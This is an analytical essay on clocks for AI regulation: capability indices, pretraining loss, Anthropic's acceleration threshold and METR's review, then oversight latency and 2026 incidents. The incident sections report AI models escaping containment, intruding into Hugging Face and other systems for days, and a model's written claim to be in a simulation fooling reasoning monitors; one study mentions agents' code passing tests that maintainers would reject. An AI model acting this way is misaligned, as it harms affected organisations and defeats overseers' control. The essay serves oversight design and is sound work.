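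Figures for the AI sector come out faster, but the sector also changes faster. Epoch AI's October estimate used sales by the chipmaker Nvidia only up to July, a gap of three months, or a third of a nine-month doubling. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its new Rubin chips, but the estimate did not include those sales. Growth seemed to be slowing further, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the slowdown was real or a lull before the new chips. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. The October figure of nine months covers newly added capacity, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a regulator who chose one over the other would move a deadline of one doubling by two months.

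Lawmakers could avoid some of this by using past growth to set the length of the next period. Each January, for example, an agency could publish the sector's latest doubling time and announce how many calendar days developers have until their next review. Later revisions would then affect only future periods.

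## The case for measured capability progress

A capability clock measures what AI models can do. Testers give each new model a set of tasks, turn the results into a score, and count time by how far the best score so far has risen. Working time, computing power and economic output usually rise as AI improves, but they don't measure capability.

Suppose developers must repeat a risk assessment each time model capabilities improve by as much as they used to in six months. At the old pace, the assessments come six months apart. If the pace doubles, they come three months apart without anyone amending the rule. The source of the improvement doesn't matter. The reasoning training behind o1 would barely have moved a compute clock, but on a capability clock it would have brought the next assessment much closer. A better scaffold would also move the capability clock, provided testers run the model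 with that scaffold.

A clock based on measured capability progress speeds up when one source of danger, the capabilities themselves, grows faster. It doesn't measure whether safeguards have also improved.

### How an index combines many tests

No single test lasts long enough to serve as a clock, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains how to join many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a number for its capability, much as chess players have ratings. Each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) gets a number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how quickly scores climb as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects the three. For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI used

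chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer then searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known results. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap, so the index can continue after its early tests have become too easy.

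METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt them. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each. A rule would have to specify the success rate, since the horizon for 80% success is shorter.

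Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on the index in April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon in October 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four records and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the index, the time horizon and the mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is strong but the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth record, from a coding test called WeirdML,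 showed no speed-up.

### Anthropic's twice-as-fast threshold

One company already uses a threshold of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

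- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes in substantial part from automated research, and not from factors such as more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

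A footnote defines "double" as two baseline years of progress in one year. Suppose that in a baseline year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate then means growth of about

9 × 9 = 81-fold,

not 18-fold. A reader who settled for 18 would declare the threshold met at only ln 18 ÷ ln 9, or about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

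The words "or expects" also matter, because they let Anthropic meet the threshold before anyone has measured a doubling.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest attempt to read such a clock is METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

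The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. To detect a speed-up, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

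If a developer had to renew its safety case once capabilities had advanced as much as they used to in a year, the choice of estimate would move the deadline by months.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor | Calendar days in one year of past-rate progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 192 |
| Low end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 243 |
| High end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 130 |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 332 |
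| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 126 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 261 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate is "around twice" the earlier rate.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which means 80% of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI is responsible for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 38% of the current total. Staff would have to speed up by far more than that to produce it. METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

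Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

Cotra concluded from the public version and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading of "around twice", but the index alone can't establish it, because 1.9 is below 2 and the interval extends well to either side.

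### Pretraining loss as a clock

Later in November, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no test questions. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that follow. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of options. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

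OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Under the plan, as Kaplan (2026) summarises it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This would make up for a weakness of capability clocks by making the next step depend on safety work as well as on scores.

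Pachocki published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By this measure, OpenAI now makes as much progress in 90 days as it previously made in 639. By Anthropic's index, Anthropic now makes as much progress in 90 days as it previously made in 171. The two figures describe different companies, but a regulator that wanted one rule for both would have to explain the gap.

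Part of the explanation is that the old rate was very low. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, a fairer baseline would be the average from 2022 to November 2026, which is roughly 0.046 a year. The recent rate is a little over three times that average, compared with seven times the old rate. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but says METR should have included it among the possible explanations.

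A loss clock would also have nearly stopped in 2024, just when the capability index sped up. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Another is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

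In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, with loss falling much faster while two capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Since each measure has missed a change that showed up in the other, a cautious rule could require new tests when either one has advanced by a set amount.

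### When the tests become too easy

A capability clock needs tests that the best models still sometimes fail. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per index point, a model 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, and one that matches it scores 50%. A model 40 points above scores 98.2%, and one 50 points above scores 99.3%. The same 10-point gain therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only about one near the top, where a few faulty questions could hide it. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

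The usual reply is that testers can add harder benchmarks and place them on the old scale. This works if someone writes the new tests in time, but tests take longer to prepare as tasks get longer, since timing an expert on a month-long task takes a month. Loss is a useful backup because, as Lorica notes, it has held up while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Even a fresh set of tests leaves some error. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scores 154 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores on the index rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that pace the interval spans more than four months of progress. That error may be tolerable for a yearly renewal, but it makes the index useless for a 30-day deadline.

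### What one point is worth

Points on a capability index don't measure fixed amounts of ability or danger, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not add as much of either as a rise from 140 to 150. Chess ratings at least predict who will win. Loss has a mathematical definition, but Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Counting in years of past-rate progress removes part of the problem. If Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, the old and new rates would both grow tenfold and their ratio would stay the same. But a nonlinear change to the scale would change the ratio. Suppose a model's time horizon goes from one hour to four hours in the first year and to 16 in the second. Progress is four times as fast in the second year if counted in hours gained (three, then 12), but steady if counted in doublings (two each year). Epoch AI uses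 the logarithm of the time horizon, which corresponds to counting doublings. A rule can use either scale, but the drafter has to specify which, because whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on the scale.

No scale can show the score at which a model becomes dangerous, so a regulator needs separate tests of particular abilities, such as helping to build a weapon. The clock only determines how often to run those tests.

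### Which past to compare with

Every speed-up is measured against the years before it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that METR may have misread the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's had no similar speed-up until late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic's speed-up may have come from its later start on large-scale reasoning training rather than from AI doing research.

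This matters a great deal for the policy's threshold, which compares current progress with the fastest rate Anthropic has seen sustained without much AI help. If OpenAI's rate after 2024 counts, this baseline roughly doubles, and Anthropic's present rate is only somewhat above it. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits this account. METR saw evidence about the causes that nostalgebraist could not, but the public can't judge how well that evidence answers the objection.

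Analysts also choose what shape of curve to fit. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate, but this is hard to maintain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well.

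A drafter can avoid much of this by fixing the baseline before the rule takes effect. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year, and dividing that by 1.9 gives an old rate of about 15. A rule could define a year of past-rate progress as 15 points, so that new arguments about 2024 would not change anyone's deadline. The figure would be partly arbitrary, but so is a limit of 90 days. Fixing the baseline doesn't solve the problem with the twice-as-fast threshold, which also requires a judgement about what caused the speed-up.

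### When the company keeps the scores

The most informative scores belong to models that nobody outside the company can use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this affected Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

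Whether progress is measured at 1.97 or 2 times the past rate makes little difference to a deadline, since a year of past-rate progress would take 185 calendar days at the lower rate and 183 at the higher. But with a threshold at 2, the same small difference decides whether a new set of duties applies. A company that keeps its own scores is therefore under much more pressure to adjust them when large consequences depend on a single value than when a deadline shortens gradually.

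Outside review is the main answer, and it has found faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions. But these reviews depend on the company's permission. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic could redact non-public information on its own authority, and that midway through the autumn assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A law could remove that pressure by giving an agency the right to see the data and to decide which parts must stay secret.

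Public data also provide a partial check. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's break in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary index, without any internal models, so a company could not easily hide a doubling for long after releasing the models involved.

### Work that is hard to mark

Most of this evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, so companies can train models with reinforcement learning. WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, has not been a focus of that training, which may be why it showed no acceleration. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. METR's *Notes* include a study in which AI agents wrote code that passed a well-known benchmark's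 automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

This objection is weaker against a clock than against a forecast of AI's effect on jobs. If maintainers reject half of the passing code both this year and next, test scores exaggerate how useful the agents are but still correctly measure how fast they are improving. The clock is wrong only if that share changes. For example, if agents pass twice as many tests but maintainers accept a third of the passing code instead of half, useful work has grown by a factor of only 2 × (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 1.33, so a clock based on tests runs too fast.

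Revenue offers a rough check, because customers pay for work that no benchmark covers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Some of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total.

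Some of the most dangerous work is easy to score, because an attempt to break into a computer system or make a training run cheaper either succeeds or fails. Well-specified tests of these abilities may closely resemble the real work. For other abilities, an agency could ask experts once a year to judge a sample of work that had passed the automatic tests, and adjust the clock if the share they accepted had changed.

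## How fast oversight must respond to a sudden loss of control

Overseers can use wall-clock time or model time to work out how quickly they must be able to stop an agent. Capabilities, training compute and economic output barely change in an afternoon, so clocks based on them are little help during an incident.

### The latency condition

To prevent lasting harm, oversight latency must be shorter than the time the harm takes to become irreversible:

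*D* + *J* + *I* < *H*

Here *D* is the time that people or software take to detect the harmful action, *J* is the time they take to judge it, and *I* is the time they take to intervene. *H* is the time from the start of the harmful action until nobody can undo the damage.

Both sides can be in seconds, so wall-clock time may seem to settle the matter. But *H* depends on how fast the agent works. Suppose the harm takes *N* steps, the agent works at *v* steps a second, and it also has to wait *F* seconds for things it can't speed up. Then

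*H* = *N*/*v* + *F*.

Doubling an agent's speed halves *N*/*v* but leaves *F* unchanged. *F* might be a bank's settlement period, a delivery time or the wait for an official's signature. If *F* is zero, *H* approaches zero as agents get faster, while human overseers take as long as before. If *F* is large, faster agents hardly change *H*.

### A reviewer who checks every five minutes

Suppose an agent takes 30 actions a minute and a reviewer checks its log every five minutes. The reviewer needs two minutes to recognise a problem and one more to stop the agent. In the worst case the harmful work begins just after a check, and stopping it takes

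5 + 2 + 1 = 8 minutes,

in which the agent takes 240 actions. If the damage becomes irreversible after 300 actions, or ten minutes, the reviewer has two minutes to spare. A faster agent soon uses these up.

| Agent's speed | Time to reach 300 actions | Review interval needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 actions a minute | 10 minutes | Under 7 minutes |
| 60 actions a minute | 5 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
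| 100 actions a minute | 3 minutes | None is short enough |
| 300 actions a minute | 1 minute | None is short enough |

At 100 actions a minute, judging and stopping take up the whole three minutes, so even a reviewer watching constantly would be too late. Careful reading becomes impossible at much lower rates. At 30 actions a minute, each check covers 150 actions, so a two-minute check allows 0.8 seconds per action.

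A rule in model time could require a check after every 150 actions instead of every five minutes, but this doesn't limit the agent to 150 actions if it keeps working while the reviewer reads. At 60 actions a minute, it would take 180 more during a three-minute review, for a total of 330. The limit holds at every speed only if the agent pauses after 150 actions and waits for permission to continue.

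A fixed delay in the outside world also solves the problem. If the harm is a fraudulent payment and the bank holds every payment for an hour, even the fastest agent in the table needs 61 minutes to cause it, which gives the reviewer who checks every five minutes plenty of time.

### What stock markets did about it

This problem arose in stock markets long before language models. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that within the next 20. Few human investors could have understood what was happening in that time. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a heavily traded share-index future for five seconds. After the pause, the future's price stopped falling and began to recover.

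Markets already had circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall, but the index had not fallen far enough to trigger them. Regulators added pauses for individual shares. At first, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later tightened the limits for the whole market. Trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

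Under these rules, a price movement triggers the halt, however quickly it happens, and a computer imposes the halt without waiting for a person. The pause lasts minutes because traders need that long to find out what has gone wrong.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows how much a company can lose while people try to stop a faulty system. On August 1, 2012, its software sent more than four million unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Automated emails had pointed to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from servers where it was working properly. Circuit breakers protected the market more than they protected Knight, because they respond to share prices rather than one firm's losses.

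Exchanges have another advantage over AI overseers because they can cancel trades afterwards, as they did with thousands of the most extreme trades after the flash crash. This ability lengthens *H* for some kinds of market harm, but nobody can undo a leak of private data.

### Robots, and users who can wait

A language model can be too slow to act as a safety device even though it works much faster than a person. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes text exercises in which models controlled a humanoid robot using artificial sensor readings. One rule told the model to stop the robot if its camera disconnected, and the test allowed 500 milliseconds for this. Three cloud models had median response times to a command of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds, roughly 9 to 12 times the limit. A small model on a local computer took 1.26 seconds.

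A robot moving at one metre a second would travel about five metres before a typical cloud model responded. Newer models are faster, but Gemini 4 Argon took 290 milliseconds just to produce its first token, which would use more than half of the time allowed. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple monitors with fixed rules should make the time-critical stops and language models should handle only decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

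The 500-millisecond limit in this example depends on how fast the robot's body moves. A model that thinks ten times faster can react sooner, but the robot's legs don't move any faster, so the limit stays the same.

Most companies that use agents can accept much longer delays. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had built agents in use or in pilot trials. For 66% of the systems, a response time of minutes or longer was acceptable, and 17% had no set limit. Only 5 of the 20 teams interviewed needed real-time responses. Some teams ran their agents hourly or overnight.

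This leaves room for safety checks, and many companies were already using it. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which would take no more than 20 seconds at 30 actions a minute. But the data are from 2025, and in several of the 2026 incidents agents worked for many hours without a person intervening.

### How long the 2026 incidents ran

During 2026, AI models entered outside systems while their developers were testing or training them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers described the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as the first real loss of control over an AI system. The timings below come from OpenAI's technical report, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and two accounts by Anthropic, the first of which is *Investigating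 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Incident | Developer noticed | Activity ended |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into an internal OpenAI service, from June 26 | After 1 day | After 9 days |
| Internet access that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, from July 8 | After 11 days | After 12 days |
| OpenAI training run that left its restricted environment, September 20 | Within 15 minutes | After about 2 hours 50 minutes |
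| Three Anthropic incidents, the earliest in April | After up to 3 months | After 10 to 34 hours of active work per run |
| A fourth Anthropic incident, in January | After about 7 months | Within the same range |

The speed of the models made little difference to the outcome of the intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents gained internet access on July 8 and had finished by July 13, six days before OpenAI noticed anything. If they had taken twice as long, they would still have finished by about July 18. Hugging Face found the attack first and announced it on July 16.

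The agents were not especially quick either. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions. Over three to six days, that is an average of two to four actions a minute for all the agents together, though they must have worked faster at times.

In June the delay came from a decision by staff. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, a day after the intrusion into the internal service began, but the staff who investigated it advised that the run didn't need to stop. Staff took the service offline on July 5, after it failed under the load. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to earlier signs, and by OpenAI's account one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access around May 26, six weeks before the July incident. Faster detection would not have helped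 much, because the people who received the warnings underestimated them.

In September, about nine tenths of the delay came from the intervention. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. OpenAI had improved its test security after July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades were insufficient.

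Anthropic discovered its incidents only by searching its old records. It began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In one incident, a harmful upload stayed public for about an hour before the host's security system automatically removed it. By then, 15 computer systems had downloaded and run it. An hour was quick compared with the other cases, but it was too slow here because other people's computers were downloading the upload automatically.

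Telling the victims can take even longer. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics website on June 18 and that the prime minister announced it 14 weeks later, on September 24. A reporting deadline could shorten that delay, but stopping the agent sooner could not.

These figures may overstate how slow oversight is in ordinary use. The models in the July incident and in Anthropic's tests ran without the safeguards that the companies put on their released products, and both companies believe those safeguards would have caught most or all of the behaviour. But developers test their newest models internally before releasing them, so slow oversight inside a company matters even if its products are well protected.

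### Automatic stops and required approval

An automatic stop removes the time for human judgement from the latency condition. If OpenAI's automatic shutdown had worked on September 20, the run could have ended after about 15 minutes instead of 168. Developers can guard against a failed shutdown by having the run end unless a monitor keeps signalling that nothing is wrong. Bajrami and colleagues' camera rule works this way, because the robot stops if it loses sight of people.

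US lawmakers responded to the July incident with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. An order from a cabinet secretary might take hours or days, which would be too slow for an incident like the one in September. The bill could still help, because a developer that has built and tested a shutdown system for the government can also use it without an order.

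An automatic stop needs a trigger, which is much easier to define for a market than for an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that a kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should set it off. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause a kind of harm that nobody anticipated. The paper also questions whether companies can rely on undoing an agent's work, since this requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions can't be reversed.

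If an agent needs approval before irreversible acts, its overseers don't have to react faster than it can act. The agent proposes an action and waits, so overseers can detect and judge a problem before the harm starts. Someone still has to decide in advance which acts are irreversible, but a short list, such as deleting data, spending money and publishing files, is easier to write than a list of everything that might go wrong.

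The weak point is the person who gives the approval. If one action in a hundred needs approval, an agent that takes 30 actions a minute makes 18 requests an hour. At 300 actions a minute it makes 180, or one every 20 seconds. Either the agent spends most of its time waiting, or the reviewer starts approving requests without reading them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the second outcome "approval fatigue". They suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and showing reviewers related actions together.

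### Slower agents and faster monitors

Overseers can also slow the agent down until people can keep up. In the example above, the reviewer needs up to eight minutes and the harm takes 300 actions, so the agent must stay below

300 ÷ 8 = 37.5 actions a minute.

Many users would accept a limit on how many actions an agent can take per minute, if Pan and colleagues' survey is still a fair guide. The limit has to cover all copies of an agent combined, because ten copies that each take 30 actions a minute can split a harmful task and take 300 in total. A limit doesn't prevent harm that takes only one action, such as erasing a database. It also won't appeal to a company that bought the agent for its speed.

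AI monitors are meant to keep up with the agent rather than slow it down. If the monitor and the agent are similar models on similar hardware, faster chips speed up both. A monitor that needs 20 steps to recognise a 300-step attack will then do so before the attack ends, however fast the chips are. This is the only remedy for which the whole latency condition can be expressed in model time.

A monitor can be slower than the agent it checks if the agent waits for its answer. Suppose each action takes two seconds and each check takes five. An agent that waits for a check before every action slows from 30 actions a minute to about 8.6. If a person did the checks and took two minutes for each, the agent would complete only about one action every two minutes. The agent loses far less time if only risky actions have to wait.

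Anthropic tested several monitors on its own past incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because they treated the model's written claim to be in a simulation as true. A fast monitor can also make mistakes. The blocking monitors' results are weaker evidence than they seem, since Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

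### Doubts about human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. A person must be able to notice unexpected behaviour and halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues call the assumptions behind this requirement naive. They doubt that people can follow what agents are doing in real time when the agents work at superhuman speed and in large numbers. They add that the Act requires providers to design for oversight but doesn't clearly require the companies that use the systems to carry it out.

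Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. In the latency condition, *D* and *J* then grow over the same years that faster agents shrink *H*.

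Mitchell and colleagues aren't persuaded that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that a tired reviewer won't read a better log either, so companies also need breaks, rotation and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

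They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This would let a company measure *D* and *J*. The two minutes in the example above are a guess, and most companies' figures probably are too.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI Act already covers agents, and that the technical standards for Article 14 will have to deal with the gap in oversight that long chains of independent action create. It also argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If that is right, the Act is stricter than Gardhouse and colleagues fear, and some fast agents could not lawfully do high-risk work in the EU. But a legal duty to oversee an agent doesn't help anyone read its log faster, so the practical objection remains.

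The doubts are most convincing when people have to watch an agent and intervene while it works. They are weaker when people decide beforehand what an agent may do alone and then have time to think once a machine has paused it. Stock exchanges rely on people in this second way.

### Which clock fits which incident

Model time is the better measure when the agent's own steps take up nearly all of *H*, such as when it copies data, deletes files or moves through a computer network. In these cases, a mandatory pause after a set number of actions gives the same protection however fast the agent runs.

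Wall-clock time is better when something outside the model sets the pace. A robot's stopping time depends on how fast its body moves, and the harmful upload spread as fast as other computers fetched it. If a fraud takes 300 actions and the bank holds payments for an hour, an agent taking five actions a minute works for as long as the hold lasts. If the agent is faster, the hold accounts for most of *H*, so overseers can plan in minutes without knowing the agent's exact speed.

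Wall-clock time is also the right measure of how quickly overseers respond. In June and September, most of OpenAI's delay came after an alert had gone off, while people decided what to do or a shutdown failed. A company can find such delays by rehearsing a shutdown and timing it. It should also do this at night and at weekends, since agents can run at any hour.

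## How long a safety case or a commitment stays valid

Stopping a harmful agent takes minutes or hours, but a safety case has to hold for weeks or months. In that time, the model, its tools, its users and its attackers can change. The case stays valid until one of these changes breaks an assumption it relies on.

### What puts a safety case out of date

In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions of its own. It also listed circumstances that would cast doubt on extending the argument to later models, and these circumstances follow different clocks.

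| What changes | Example from Anthropic's list | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets stronger | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress | Capability progress |
| The training run gets bigger | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains equal to a fivefold rise in compute | Effective compute |
| Methods around the model improve | A new method more than halves the failure rate on a sabotage test | Calendar time, for lack of a better measure |
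| People use the model in new ways | A major government relies on it for high-stakes decisions | Deployment decisions |
| Researchers find a weakness | A study shows that a model could fool the safety audit | Calendar time |

Measured capability is the natural clock for judging when a stronger model has made a safety case or commitment out of date. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as in early 2025, as METR estimated, three months of progress at the early-2025 rate now takes about 48 days.

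Better tools can raise the risk from a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 making clear errors in tasks that took more than tens of minutes. In its review, METR thought the model might do hour-long software tasks reliably with very expensive scaffolding, such as running it 1,000 times and taking a vote. METR didn't think this made sabotage likely, partly because of the cost. But such methods get cheaper, so an argument that relies on their cost needs a renewal date too.

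A company can give an old model access to its servers in an afternoon. New uses like this don't follow any clock, so a rule that covers them has to name the event, such as giving a model server access.

New attacks depend on how many people look for them and how hard, which neither compute nor test scores measure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new attacks and better scaffolding can both require new safeguards even if a model's capabilities stay the same. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to fix newly discovered weaknesses promptly in models above a certain level of danger, and suggested a deadline of half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If attackers needed 20 days to cause such harm, Anthropic would have ten days to fix the weakness, and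 if AI help cut the attackers' time to four days, Anthropic would have two.

The tests behind a safety case can also become less valid as companies learn to do well on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI companies, testers and customers. In the simulation, keeping test details private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulated market is very simplified, so the result is a reason to try private tests but doesn't prove that they stay valid longer.

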